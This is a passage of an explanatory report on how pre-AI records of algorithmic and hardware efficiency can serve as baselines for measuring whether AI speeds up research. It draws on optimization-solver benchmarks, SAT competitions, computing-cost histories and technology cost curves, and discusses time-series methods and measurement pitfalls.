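# Pre-AI records of algorithmic efficiency as baselines for measuring AI's effect on progress

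## What a baseline for algorithmic progress is

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as sorting a list, finding the cheapest delivery route, or training a neural network. Researchers and programmers keep finding algorithms that reach the same result with less work, and for a handful of problems, people have recorded these gains over years or decades. Now that AI systems have begun to help people improve algorithms, anyone who wants to know whether progress is faster can use these records to see how fast it was before. That earlier pace, along with its usual variation, is the baseline.

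Algorithmic efficiency means how little computation an algorithm needs to reach a fixed result. For some textbook problems, people can calculate this on paper. A simple sorting method takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n² for a list of n items, while quicksort takes, on average, a number proportional to n log n. For a million items, that is about a trillion steps compared with about twenty million. Most practical problems have no such formula, so people measure efficiency instead. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the arithmetic operations needed to train later networks to the accuracy that the image classifier AlexNet reached in 2012. By 2019 the count had fallen by a factor of 44. An efficiency series is a set of dated, comparable measurements like these for one problem.

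### Separating the algorithm from the machine

Suppose a program needs 80 minutes to draw up a school timetable. Some years later, a new program on a new computer does the same job in 10 minutes. To find out where the eightfold speed-up came from, we can run the old program on the new computer. If that takes 20 minutes, the new computer accounts for a factor of 4, and the remaining factor of 2 is the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

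*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) studies solvers for mixed-integer linear programs, which are planning problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. Over two decades, the hardware became about 20 times faster and the algorithms about 50 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 1,000 times. For linear programs without the whole-number condition, the algorithms became only about nine times faster.

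Speed-ups do not divide into hardware and algorithmic shares as cleanly as the arithmetic suggests. To estimate the hardware's share, Koch and colleagues ran one old solver on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern processor. The modern processor was 21 times faster on average, but the speed-up ranged from 16 to nearly 47 depending on the problem. Old code also leaves much of a new machine idle, because it was written for one core and an older instruction set, and new code often will not run on an old machine at all. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020), which compared new solvers on a 1999 computer with old solvers on a 2019 one, also concedes that the two kinds of progress cannot be separated entirely. Programmers design algorithms around hardware features, and engineers design hardware with algorithms in mind. A figure such as "50 times" therefore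 holds for a particular machine and a particular set of problems.

### Slopes and counterfactuals

Because gains in efficiency multiply, people plot them on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so a rise from 1 to 2 takes up as much height as a rise from 50 to 100. On an ordinary scale, an algorithm that doubles in efficiency every two years looks flat for a long time and then shoots up, even though its pace is constant. On a logarithmic scale it traces a straight line, whose slope is the rate of improvement per year. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain, for instance, is one doubling every 16 months, or three quarters of a doubling a year. People can also compare slopes between series measured in different units, such as seconds and dollars.

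Whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, an early survey of such records, points out that progress which slows by one measure always speeds up by some other. Each time a chess program's speed doubles, the number of positions it examines also doubles, while its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rises by a steady amount. Elo is already a logarithmic scale, since a fixed gap in points corresponds to fixed odds of winning. A claim of acceleration means little without a stated scale, preferably one that researchers named before looking at the data.

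To judge whether something changed at a given date, one extends the old line past it. The extension is the counterfactual: an estimate of what would have happened had the old conditions continued. Epidemiologists have used this method, the interrupted time series, to assess vaccines and helmet laws, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, set out its usual model. For an efficiency series E with a suspected break at time t₀, and with time after the break counted from t₀, it becomes:

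log E = a + b·t + c·X + d·(t − t₀)·X

Here X is 0 before the break and 1 after it. The old slope is b, and the line a + b·t, extended past t₀, is the counterfactual. The term c is a level shift, a one-time jump after which the old slope resumes, and d is a change in the slope.

Suppose efficiency doubles every two years for ten years, reaching 32 times its starting value. Four more years at that pace would bring it to 128, but the measured value is 256. The slope may have risen from half a doubling a year to three quarters, or a single lucky discovery may have doubled efficiency overnight, after which growth continued at the old rate. One measurement at year 14 fits both explanations, but by year 20 the faster slope would put efficiency nearly three times as high as the single discovery would. Telling them apart requires measurements spread over the years after the break. Under either explanation,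 the 128 is a counterfactual estimate. *Creating effective interrupted time series graphs* recommends drawing the counterfactual as a dashed line so that readers don't mistake it for data.

### Why the comparison matters

Interest in the question centres on AI research itself. If AI systems speed up the development of better ones, each generation could bring the next one sooner. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could hasten both the benefits of AI and its destructive uses, and could leave institutions less time to respond. It proposes yearly gains in compute efficiency as one of fourteen quantities that companies and outsiders should track.

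Forecasts differ widely on how strong the loop is. Much of the debate depends on how much efficiency rises when cumulative research effort doubles. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains that automated research could keep accelerating if efficiency more than doubles, but that the process dies out if it less than doubles. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. In a pilot study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters gave an 18% chance that AI would soon fit as much progress as was made from 2018 to 2024 into two years, assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

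A baseline can also help determine when a company's obligations apply. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold defined this way. The threshold is met when overall progress in capabilities reaches, or the company expects it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Applying it therefore requires an estimate of the earlier rate as well as the current or expected one.

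AI companies have, in principle, better evidence than public efficiency series. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the most informative data, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, belong to the laboratories, and that much of what they do report comes from researchers with a motive to stress AI's contribution. Outsiders can check public series, and some go back well before anyone had such a motive.

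### When "pre-AI" ends

Lopez Bernal and colleagues illustrate their method with a change that has an exact date. Italy banned smoking in public places on 10 January 2005, and monthly hospital admissions for acute coronary events were then about 11% lower than the earlier trend implied. There is no single date when algorithm researchers began using AI. "Pre-AI" can therefore only mean the time before AI tools contributed materially to the work behind a given series, and that time ended at different dates for different series.

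Several fields used machine learning years before they used language models. *SATzilla* (2011) describes a program that uses learned models to choose among existing solvers for SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. A version entered the SAT competition in 2003, and an improved one took first place in three categories in 2007. Bonami, Lodi and Zarpellon (2020) report that release 12.10 of the commercial optimization solver CPLEX contains a trained classifier that makes one decision about problems with quadratic terms. To their knowledge, this was the first such end-to-end use of machine learning in a commercial solver. Since May 2020, the rival solver Xpress has by default used a learned model to choose how to rescale a problem's numbers before solving (Berthold and Hendel, *Learning to Scale Mixed-Integer Programs*). Koch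 and colleagues used a later release of Xpress among their modern solvers, so even their comparison of 2001 with 2020 includes a little machine learning on the 2020 side. The chess engine Stockfish adopted a neural network for evaluating positions in 2020, as the project announced in *Introducing NNUE evaluation*.

These examples mostly concern AI as part of the finished algorithm. Using AI to search for better algorithms bears more directly on whether research is speeding up, and it also predates language models. The last point in Hernandez and Brown's series is EfficientNet, a network whose designers credited much of its performance to automated architecture search, in which a program rather than a person tries out network designs. EfficientNet improved on the previous record by a factor of 1.8. An analyst would have to drop that point to get a baseline free of automation, but could keep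 it if the baseline only needs to exclude language models.

Recent tests show that the choice of baseline period remains open. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for changes of slope in public records and took January 2026 as its candidate breakpoint (*How much has discovery accelerated?*). METR later investigated Anthropic and compared the company's current pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That comparison period was hardly free of AI, since by 2025, 47% of software developers in a survey that Chan and colleagues cite were using AI tools daily.

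If the analyst sets the break too late, the baseline includes gains that AI helped to produce, which steepens the old slope and makes the later change look smaller than it was. Setting the break too early also makes the change look smaller, because the AI period then includes years in which AI did little. Trying many dates and keeping the one with the most striking result is worse, because some date will look striking by chance. Lopez Bernal and colleagues therefore advise deciding what form the effect should take before looking at the outcome, including whether to expect a jump or a change of slope and with what delay.

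### What a usable baseline requires

The target must stay the same, because a change in running time doesn't measure efficiency if this year's programs solve different problems from last year's or solve them to a different standard. But a target can become too easy. By Hernandez and Brown's count, AI systems took 15 years to reach human-level performance on the handwritten digits of the MNIST test, seven years on the photographs of ImageNet, and nine months on the language test GLUE. A fixed target also doesn't track the best attainable score, which, as Chan and colleagues note, may stay the same while reaching a score of 50% takes less and less computation.

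A baseline must either hold hardware fixed or separate its effect from the algorithm's. The cleanest way is to run every version on one machine. *The AI Index* did this with SAT solvers from 2016 to 2020, testing them all on the same 400 problems. Otherwise, according to its 2021 report, faster computers would be mistaken for better solvers. Counting operations instead of seconds, as Hernandez and Brown did, also works. Where neither is possible, one can follow Grace and subtract an estimate of the hardware's contribution, but any error in that estimate carries over into the measured rate of algorithmic progress.

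A baseline needs many dated points from before AI's arrival, because a slope drawn through only a few may be an accident of timing. Epoch AI gives an extreme case in which one AI model matched another's performance with about a fifth of the training compute and came out about a month later. Taken literally, the pair implies a 5¹²-fold gain per year, or about 244 million-fold. More points make a test more sensitive, but Lopez Bernal and colleagues caution that if the trend changed long ago, the oldest points describe a pace that had already ended.

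Somebody must also continue the series after AI arrives, using the same rules. If the record stops, there is no later rate of progress to compare with the earlier one. A change in the method of measurement around the time of a suspected break can also create a false one. Continuing a series can be hard because old programs get lost or stop working. When Fichte and colleagues gathered SAT solvers from around 2000, they found that the source code of one, siege, was apparently lost after its author retired, and that the surviving copy of another, BerkMin, would not run on a modern system.

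The last requirement is a record of research inputs, meaning the labour, money and computing power spent on producing improvements, and of who or what made each one. Adding researchers can make a slope steeper or merely keep it from flattening. Hernandez and Brown cite the finding that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly warns that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace of AI research. Without figures for inputs, an unchanged slope could mean that AI contributed nothing, or that it made up for problems that had become harder. Grace found inputs harder to measure than results even for a chess program with a single author, since nobody knew how many hours that person had put in or how many of the ideas came from others.

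## Cost and speed records of computing hardware and other technologies

Records of computing hardware go back much further than records of algorithms. Hardware records track the cost or speed of each operation rather than the number of operations a task needs, so they can't replace a record of algorithmic efficiency. But they can show how steadily a technology improved over decades in which AI played no part, and how often the pace changed without it.

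### Computing costs since 1850

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compiled the speeds and prices of 253 devices, from early calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He measured speed in multiples of the speed of a person with pencil and paper, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He calculated cost by spreading each machine's price over its working life and adding estimated running costs. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

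Until the 1940s, computing improved by around 3% a year, probably close to the average for the whole economy. Then engineers replaced mechanical parts with relays and vacuum tubes, and the cost of a computation began to halve about every 18 months. Nordhaus tried to date this change with a Chow test, which checks whether two trend lines fit the data better than one. The best-fitting year was 1944, but even with a change of slope this large, the data could not clearly separate it from the years on either side.

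The pace kept changing after the war. In the decade from 1975, costs took a little over three years to halve, and in the decade from 1985 they took about eleven months. Nordhaus found no explanation for the slowdown, which his regression places in the 1970s, though a simpler comparison of decades shows it starting in the 1960s. Costs fell more than three times as fast after 1985 as in the decade before, and if researchers had adopted some new tool around then, people would probably have credited it with the speedup.

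To cover such a long period, Nordhaus had to combine several measures of speed. For machines before about 1944, he used the time needed for an addition. For later ones, he used formulas that also account for memory and word length, and for recent ones, benchmarks, which are standard sets of test programs. Combining these measures seems to introduce little error over the long run. A Dell computer did plain arithmetic about 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion times on the combined index. Over short periods, the choice of benchmark matters more. For the same 30 computers, released over 11 months, performance per dollar rose at 46% a year on one benchmark and 27% on another, and the benchmarks' publishers could not explain the difference. Early data are also limited, as Nordhaus considers the data reasonably reliable for only 12 devices from before 1940.

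Moore's law is better known than Nordhaus's series but narrower, because it counts the components on a chip rather than measuring speed or cost. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the forecast to every two years. The computing costs in Nordhaus's series had already been falling fast for two decades by 1965, and from 1982 to 2001 his measure of computing power grew faster than Moore's law implied. Moore's forecast held for about 50 years, according to the chapter *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026) in Hennessy and Patterson's computer architecture textbook. By 2022 Apple's M2 chip had 20 billion transistors, about a fifth of what continued doubling would have produced.

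### Unit costs of 66 technologies

Researchers also use "Moore's law" for any cost that falls by a steady percentage each year. Béla Nagy and collaborators built the Performance Curve Database at the Santa Fe Institute to find out how common that pattern is. The database holds the costs of many technologies per unit of output, such as the price of a solar panel per watt of capacity.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) contains the best-known selection from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, with a few additions. It uses the data that was available, so its 66 series are varied. Chemicals and metals account for 43 of them, and the rest include beer, milk, cars, crude oil and DNA sequencing. Only four cover hardware (transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes), and none covers an algorithm.

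METR plots some of these series in *How much has discovery accelerated?* and calls them a pre-AI baseline, noting that they end in 2013. The label is fair, since language models could not have helped make plastics or memory chips cheaper by then. But many of the series stopped long before 2013. The chemical data, for instance, come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. No one has extended the set, and Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) republishes it with the same final year. The database therefore has no later data to compare with the baseline. METR separates it from the seven algorithm series in which it looks for a recent change, and warns that only the slopes are comparable, because each technology has its own unit.

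The series are also short. Most have 15 or 20 yearly points, the transistor series has 38, and the longest, for American milk, has 79.

### How well past slopes predict later ones

A baseline is useful only if the past rate of improvement is a reasonable guide to the future rate. Two studies tested this on the Santa Fe data by hindcasting, which means picking a past date and forecasting the years after it using only earlier data.

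Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six proposed laws for predicting cost, using data on 62 technologies. They included a technology only if its unit had kept the same function and its cost and production figures both ran for at least ten years without a gap. The longest series covered 39 years. Under Moore's law, in its general sense, cost depends only on time. Its main rival, Wright's law, is named after an engineer who studied aircraft production in the 1930s. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The other four laws used annual production, a one-year delay, or combinations of these factors.

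Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. One formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Wright's and Moore's laws performed similarly because production of almost every technology grew roughly exponentially. When production grows at a steady rate, a cost that falls with production also falls steadily with time.

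If production suddenly grows faster, Moore's law predicts that costs will keep falling at the same rate, whereas Wright's law predicts that they will fall faster. The Santa Fe data can hardly distinguish between the two laws, because production so rarely departed from its trend. An analyst who extends a pre-AI trend to estimate progress without AI is assuming that progress depends on time, or that other inputs would have kept growing as before.

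Nagy and colleagues also found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws (formulas) used to forecast them.

Farmer and Lafond used only the generalized Moore's law, in a version where each year's unexpected change carries over into later years, and asked how large its forecast errors should be. They excluded 13 of the 66 technologies, among them crude oil and nuclear power, because their data showed no significant improvement. For the remaining 53, they estimated each slope from only the five latest yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts to check.

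The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicted. Estimating the slope from more years, up to 16, reduced the errors by roughly the amount expected if slopes were constant. Past slopes therefore help predict future ones, and longer records help more. Costs tended to fall somewhat less than predicted in forecasts more than about 11 years ahead. The selection of technologies probably also makes the method look slightly better than it is, since a forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies would show significant improvement.

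Farmer and Lafond mention several clear structural breaks in these trends but did not model them separately. They conclude only that breaks were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts on average. This is less reassuring for someone testing a single series for the effect of AI, because a break that has little effect on the average over 53 technologies can still occur in the series being tested.

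### Why processor growth changed pace

The record of single-processor speed shows how much a rate of improvement can change without AI. Manufacturers test their machines on SPECint, an integer benchmark from the industry consortium SPEC that uses tasks such as compiling code and compressing files. Hennessy and Patterson trace the results back to a 1978 computer, the VAX-11/780, and divide them into five periods. The 2019 edition of their chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, and the 2026 edition agree on why the rate of improvement changed but not on all the rates.

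| Period | Growth per year, 2019 edition | Growth per year, 2026 edition | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 22% | 25% | Better chip technology |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 52% | New processor designs, especially RISC |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 23% | Limits on power and on running instructions in parallel |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | under 12% | Limits on dividing one program among several cores |
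| After 2015 | 3.5% | 9% | End or slowing of Moore's law |

The acceleration of 1986 came from RISC processors, whose simpler instructions made it easier to work on several at once and to keep frequently needed data close to the processor. The slowdown of 2003 came from the end of Dennard scaling. For decades, smaller transistors had used proportionally less power, so chips could run faster without overheating. That stopped around 2004 because engineers could not lower the voltage and current any further and keep the circuits dependable. Clock rates had risen by almost 40% a year but have since grown by less than 2% a year.

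Manufacturers then put several processor cores on each chip, but extra cores help only with work that can run in parallel. If a tenth of a program has to run step by step, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster.

Each change has a convincing explanation in hindsight, but the size of the slowdown after 2003 was much less clear while it was happening. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) cites an Nvidia scientist who put growth at about 5% a year and an AMD graph that suggested speeds had begun to fall. Hennessy and Patterson's figure for 2003 to 2011 is 23% a year. The estimate in the last row of the table, for the years since 2015, is similarly uncertain. It rose from 3.5% to 9% a year between the two editions, which changes the doubling time from 20 years to eight. Anyone who tests for an effect of AI today has to work with an equally short stretch of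 recent data.

Counterfactual estimates based on the same measured speeds can also differ greatly depending on the assumed growth rate. By 2003, processors were about 25 times as fast as they would have been if growth had stayed at 25% a year. The 2026 edition of *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* also gives a comparison that assumes better chip technology alone would have delivered 35% a year, which reduces the contribution of the new designs to a factor of 7.5.

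Software also affects the hardware record. Since 2007, the fastest SPECint results have come from machines using automatic parallelization, which spreads a program over several cores, so these results no longer measure the speed of a single core. SPEC has also replaced its test programs several times. Of the 82 programs in the six releases from 1989 to 2017, only six appeared in three or more releases. Hennessy and Patterson link scores from different releases using computers that were tested on two of the releases.

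Whether a trend appears to change in a given year can depend on the measure used. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) uses SPEC results to extend Nordhaus's work to 2022. The speed at which processors finish a single task began to grow more slowly around 2005, but the number of tasks they finish in a given time kept growing at about the old pace until around 2015.

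Coyle and Hampton's estimates imply that the cost of computation, measured by integer tests of throughput, halved every 14 months from 2000 to 2005, every 2.8 years in the following decade, and about every six years from 2015 to 2022. For graphics processors, which now do much of the computing for AI, costs declined about two fifths more slowly after 2015. Costs rose after 2015 on one of the four processor benchmarks, which measures single tasks with decimal arithmetic. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand for AI computing may be one reason. AI can therefore make progress look slower in a record of prices by increasing demand for chips.

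### Scatter, breaks and the missing counterfactual

These records are most useful for judging how much variation is normal. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies which improve faster also improve less evenly. By their fitted line, a cost that halves every two years would fall by about 29% a year on average, but in a third of years it would fall by less than 6% or more than 47%. A single year of unusually fast progress is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed. These numbers should be applied to algorithms with caution, because only five of the 53 technologies had costs that fell faster than about 12% a year, which leaves the line with little data at the fast rates that matter most here.

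Scatter around a trend accumulates over time, so longer forecasts are less certain. Solar panel prices fell by about 10% a year over 33 years of data, yet Farmer and Lafond still estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. A counterfactual that runs many years past the pre-AI data needs a similarly wide margin of error.

The frequency of breaks is harder to estimate. The SPECint record has four in 44 years. If breaks came at random at that rate, about a quarter of three-year windows would contain one, often enough that a break could coincide with the arrival of AI by chance. But processors are a well-known case because their growth changed so much, and the number of breaks found depends on which dates analysts test. Nordhaus tested for changes at ten-year intervals, and Coyle and Hampton chose 2015 partly to space their dates evenly.

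These records don't provide a counterfactual for algorithms after 2013. Costs of the 53 improving technologies fell at rates ranging from about 1% to about 57% a year, so there is no common rate to apply to a SAT solver or a chess engine. An estimate of how fast those programs would have improved without AI has to start from measurements of their earlier versions.

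## Solvers and chess engines measured on fixed hardware

Developers and researchers have tested successive versions of planning software, logic solvers and chess engines on the same machine, so that any measured gains come from the software. Each record of such tests is a fixed-hardware series. The series for planning software together cover 1991 to November 2026.

Progress is hard to interpret when hardware isn't held fixed. Grace found that the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades. But the computing power used to set the records grew about ten-thousandfold in the same period, and Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from better algorithms. In the areas of Grace's survey where a rough split was possible, algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware.

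Hardware can affect a comparison even when every test runs on the same machine. Koch and colleagues tested a component of the solver CPLEX that had apparently not changed between an old version and a new one. As expected, the two versions took the same number of steps and ran equally fast on one computer. When the computer's other cores were busy with another task, the component ran at half the speed. A fair comparison therefore requires the same load as well as the same machine.

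### Mixed-integer programming

In a mixed-integer program, some quantities have to be whole numbers, such as the trucks a haulage firm buys. The usual method is branch and bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number condition, which leaves a linear program that it can usually solve quickly. If the answer is 3.4 trucks, the solver splits the problem into one branch with at most three trucks and another with at least four, and repeats the process in each. The linear program's answer also limits how good any whole-number plan in that branch can be. The solver drops a branch when this limit is worse than a whole-number plan it has already found.

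The number of branches can grow exponentially, so most advances are meant to limit branching. Cutting planes, for example, are extra constraints that exclude fractional answers but no valid plans. In the tests by Koch and colleagues, solvers from around 2001 could finish two of 339 problems without branching, while solvers from 2020 could finish 25.

#### CPLEX from 1991 to 2007

*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports the most detailed early test. Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind both CPLEX and its later rival Gurobi, recompiled twelve versions of CPLEX to run on a bank of identical computers. Each version attempted 1,892 models from industry and universities, with a limit of 30,000 seconds (just over eight hours) per model. For each pair of consecutive versions, Bixby took the models that at least one of them had solved and calculated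 the geometric mean of the speed-ups, so that a few extreme cases would not dominate. Multiplying the eleven means gave a total speed-up of more than 29,000 times.

That is about 90% a year over 16 years. Grace's statement that some of these algorithms roughly doubled in speed each year rests largely on an earlier presentation of the same tests. The survey also mentions a production-planning problem that became about twice as fast to solve every year from 1988 to 2003, but Grace thought this example was very likely picked for its large gains.

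Progress was uneven. CPLEX 3.0 was nearly 5.5 times as fast as the version before it, and version 6.5, in 1998, was more than ten times as fast as its predecessor. Researchers had been publishing useful techniques for some thirty years, but commercial developers had adopted almost none of them until the CPLEX team set out to include as many as possible in version 6.5. In this series, an improvement is dated by the release that contains it, however old the idea. An AI tool that only helped programmers implement a backlog of published methods could therefore produce a similar jump without contributing any new ideas.

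Progress in linear programming, which has no whole-number condition, changed pace even more sharply. Bixby recalls a general feeling in the 1980s that the main method, the simplex algorithm, would not improve much further. Between 1988 and 2004, software improvements alone made CPLEX about 3,300 times faster at linear programs. The standard algorithms then hardly improved between 2004 and 2012. Extrapolating from past progress would therefore have greatly underestimated the gains after 1985 and overestimated those after 2004.

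#### How one history gives different slopes

The 29,000 figure depends heavily on the method. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the first and last of those CPLEX versions directly on 1,734 models and found an average speed-up of only 67.9-fold, or about 30% a year instead of 90%.

The time limit probably explains much of the gap. Within 30,000 seconds, version 1.2 could solve only 15% of Lodi's wider collection, while version 11 could solve 67%. If the old version needs a century for some model and the new one needs 100 seconds, a test that stops at 30,000 seconds can record a speed-up of at most 300. Bixby's method partly avoids this problem by testing each pair of versions on its own set of models, including ones that earlier versions could not solve. But multiplying the results assumes that a gain on one set of models would carry over to another, so Bixby calls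 the total a projection.

The table converts other comparisons to yearly gains in speed. Each row's old and new programs ran on the same machine. The 1997–2002 and 2002–2012 results come from earlier studies that Koch and colleagues summarize.

| Programs compared | Years | Speed-up | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.2 to 11, release by release | 1991–2007 | 29,000 | 90% |
| CPLEX 1.2 and 11, directly | 1991–2007 | 68 | 30% |
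| CPLEX 5.0 and 8.0 | 1997–2002 | 12 | 64% |
| CPLEX 8.0 and 12.5 | 2002–2012 | 4.7 | 17% |
| Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 | 2009–2012 | 16 | about 150% |
| Best solvers of each period | 2001–2020 | 50 | 22% |
| Gurobi 9.5 to 13.0, release by release | 2021–2025 | 1.5 | 11% |
| Gurobi 13.0 and 14.0 | 2025–2026 | 1.26 | 26% |

Most of the later rates are lower, which suggests that progress slowed long before language models existed, but the differences can't all reflect real changes of pace. The CPLEX comparison that ends in 2012 and the early Gurobi one overlap by three years, and the leading commercial solvers were about equally fast on average around 2010. Yet one comparison gives 17% a year and the other about 150%. Joining rows from this table into a single baseline would create breaks caused only by the choice of test models and the averaging method.

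#### The best solvers of 2001 and 2020

Koch and colleagues handled the time limit differently, calculating a speed-up only for the 105 of the 339 problems that both generations could solve within 24 hours. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one, since a user who needs an answer can choose either. This produced the 50-fold gain, or 22% a year.

Problems that only the new solvers could solve were reported separately. Of the 240 problems in the main benchmark set of MIPLIB, a public library of mixed-integer programs, there were 149 that no old solver could solve within a day on a modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average to solve these.

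If Koch and colleagues had combined their results into one speed-up figure, they could have made it almost as large as they liked, for the same programs, by raising the time limit or the penalty for failures. Counting each failure as the full time limit gives a speed-up of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Counting each failure as ten times the limit, a common practice known as PAR-10, raises the 24-hour figure to 1,647, and counting it as a hundred times the limit raises it to 8,125.

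The comparison holds the computer and the problems fixed but not the number of cores in use. The new solvers could use up to eight threads, while the old ones mostly used one, so part of the gain comes from software that takes advantage of newer hardware. Developers had also tuned their recent solvers on MIPLIB problems, which favours the new solvers. More fundamentally, the study compares only two dates, so it gives an average rate of improvement over twenty years and can't show when the pace changed.

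#### Gurobi's yearly releases, including November 2026

Gurobi's developers test each release against the previous one and publish the average speed-up on models that take longer than a second. They usually also report the speed-up on hard models, which take longer than 100 seconds. In 2022, Gurobi reported a speed-up of 13%, or 24% on hard models. The figures for the next release, Gurobi 11.0, were 8.6% and 12.4%. Gurobi (2024) reported 13.1% and 18.9% for version 12.0.

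Gurobi's 2025 release gained 8.2% in speed on mixed-integer programs, and 15.9% on hard ones, according to the table in *More Speed, More Ways to Solve*. *How much has discovery accelerated?* lists the 2025 gain as 0.6%, which is the figure for linear programs. With the 8.2% figure, the four releases from 2022 to 2025 together made the solver about 1.5 times as fast, rather than 1.4 times.

The next release came after METR had collected its data. In November 2026, Gurobi's *What's New* reported that version 14.0 solves mixed-integer programs 26% faster than version 13.0. On a logarithmic scale, that gain is larger than any from the previous four releases and more than twice their average. The gain for linear programs also rose, from 0.6% to 23%.

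This is the most recent figure in any of the solver series, but it is too early to treat it as a sign of acceleration. Gurobi did not report hard models separately this time. If the 26% describes a harder set than the earlier overall figures do, it barely exceeds the 24% reported for hard models in 2022. As CPLEX 6.5 showed, one large release is also not enough to tell a one-time jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress. In its announcement, Gurobi attributes the gains to separate innovations for each type of problem and doesn't credit AI with any of them, although companies have no duty to disclose how their programmers work.

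Gurobi also publishes a running total of its gains since version 1.1, from 2009, but the published totals are inconsistent. Gurobi first put the total at 91-fold, then at 92-fold with version 13.0. With version 14.0, Gurobi's *Unmatched Performance* lowered it to 84-fold. Taken at face value, this drop means the solver became slower in a year when its developers reported their largest recent gain.

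The likely reason is that the test changed. Between the last two readings, the company replaced a four-core Intel processor with an eight-core AMD one and revised its collection of more than 9,000 models. The total also counts only hard models and uses the PAR-10 penalty, so it depends heavily on which models the oldest version fails to solve. All versions within a reading run on one machine, but numbers copied from the website each year would not form a fixed-hardware series.

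The way Gurobi selects models adds a smaller distortion. The test includes a model only if at least one version can solve it within 10,000 seconds. When a new release is the first to solve a model, that model is added to the test and counts as a failure for every older version, which raises the measured gain.

Counting failures instead of multiplying speed-ups avoids the penalty. Gurobi (2021) did this for ten versions on one computer. Of about 4,150 models, version 1.1 failed on 1,259, version 5.0 on 796 and version 9.5 on 122. The largest drop in failures, 279 models, came between versions 6.0 and 7.0. But the count can't go below zero, so it has to level off even if the solver keeps improving.

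#### The MIPLIB solution log

MIPLIB also keeps a public log of solutions. When someone finds a better solution to an open problem, or proves that a known one is the best possible, the maintainers can add it to the next update. METR counted 28 updates up to August 2026, with hundreds of improved solutions and fewer proofs, and found no increase in the rate.

The log holds the problems fixed but almost nothing else. MIPLIB classifies a problem as easy if a standard solver can finish it within an hour on an ordinary desktop computer, and as hard if solving it took longer or needed unusual hardware or methods. A contributor can therefore get into the log by using a larger machine. NVIDIA, for example, used graphics processors to find new solutions to four open problems. Better algorithms may well have contributed too, but the log provides no way to separate their effect from that of the hardware.

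Another weakness is that updates arrive in bursts, which depend on when people send in their results and when a maintainer has time to process them. The two largest waves came in December 2019 and February 2020, and the second brought 91 improved solutions, according to MIPLIB. Two updates in the autumn of 2022 brought only 13 in total. In 2024, MIPLIB changed the status of 30 problems at once. Solved problems also drop out of the pool, so a slower rate could mean that only the most difficult ones remain. MIPLIB's latest list of easy problems dates from January 2026, so the record is current, but it shows which problems people have solved, not how much computation they needed.

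### Satisfiability

A satisfiability (SAT) solver tries to find values for a formula's true-or-false variables that make the formula true, or to prove that none exist. Chip designers use such formulas to check circuits for errors. Like mixed-integer programs, SAT problems can take exponentially long in the worst case, and solvers succeed by using shortcuts that work on the problems people actually have.

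The SAT Competition's organisers have held it every year or two since 2002 and publish every running time. Grace used 190,074 results from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 contests. The hardware was the same in 2007 and 2009. In 2011, the organisers switched to newer processors with a slightly lower clock speed and much more memory, so the comparison between 2009 and 2011 is not strictly on fixed hardware.

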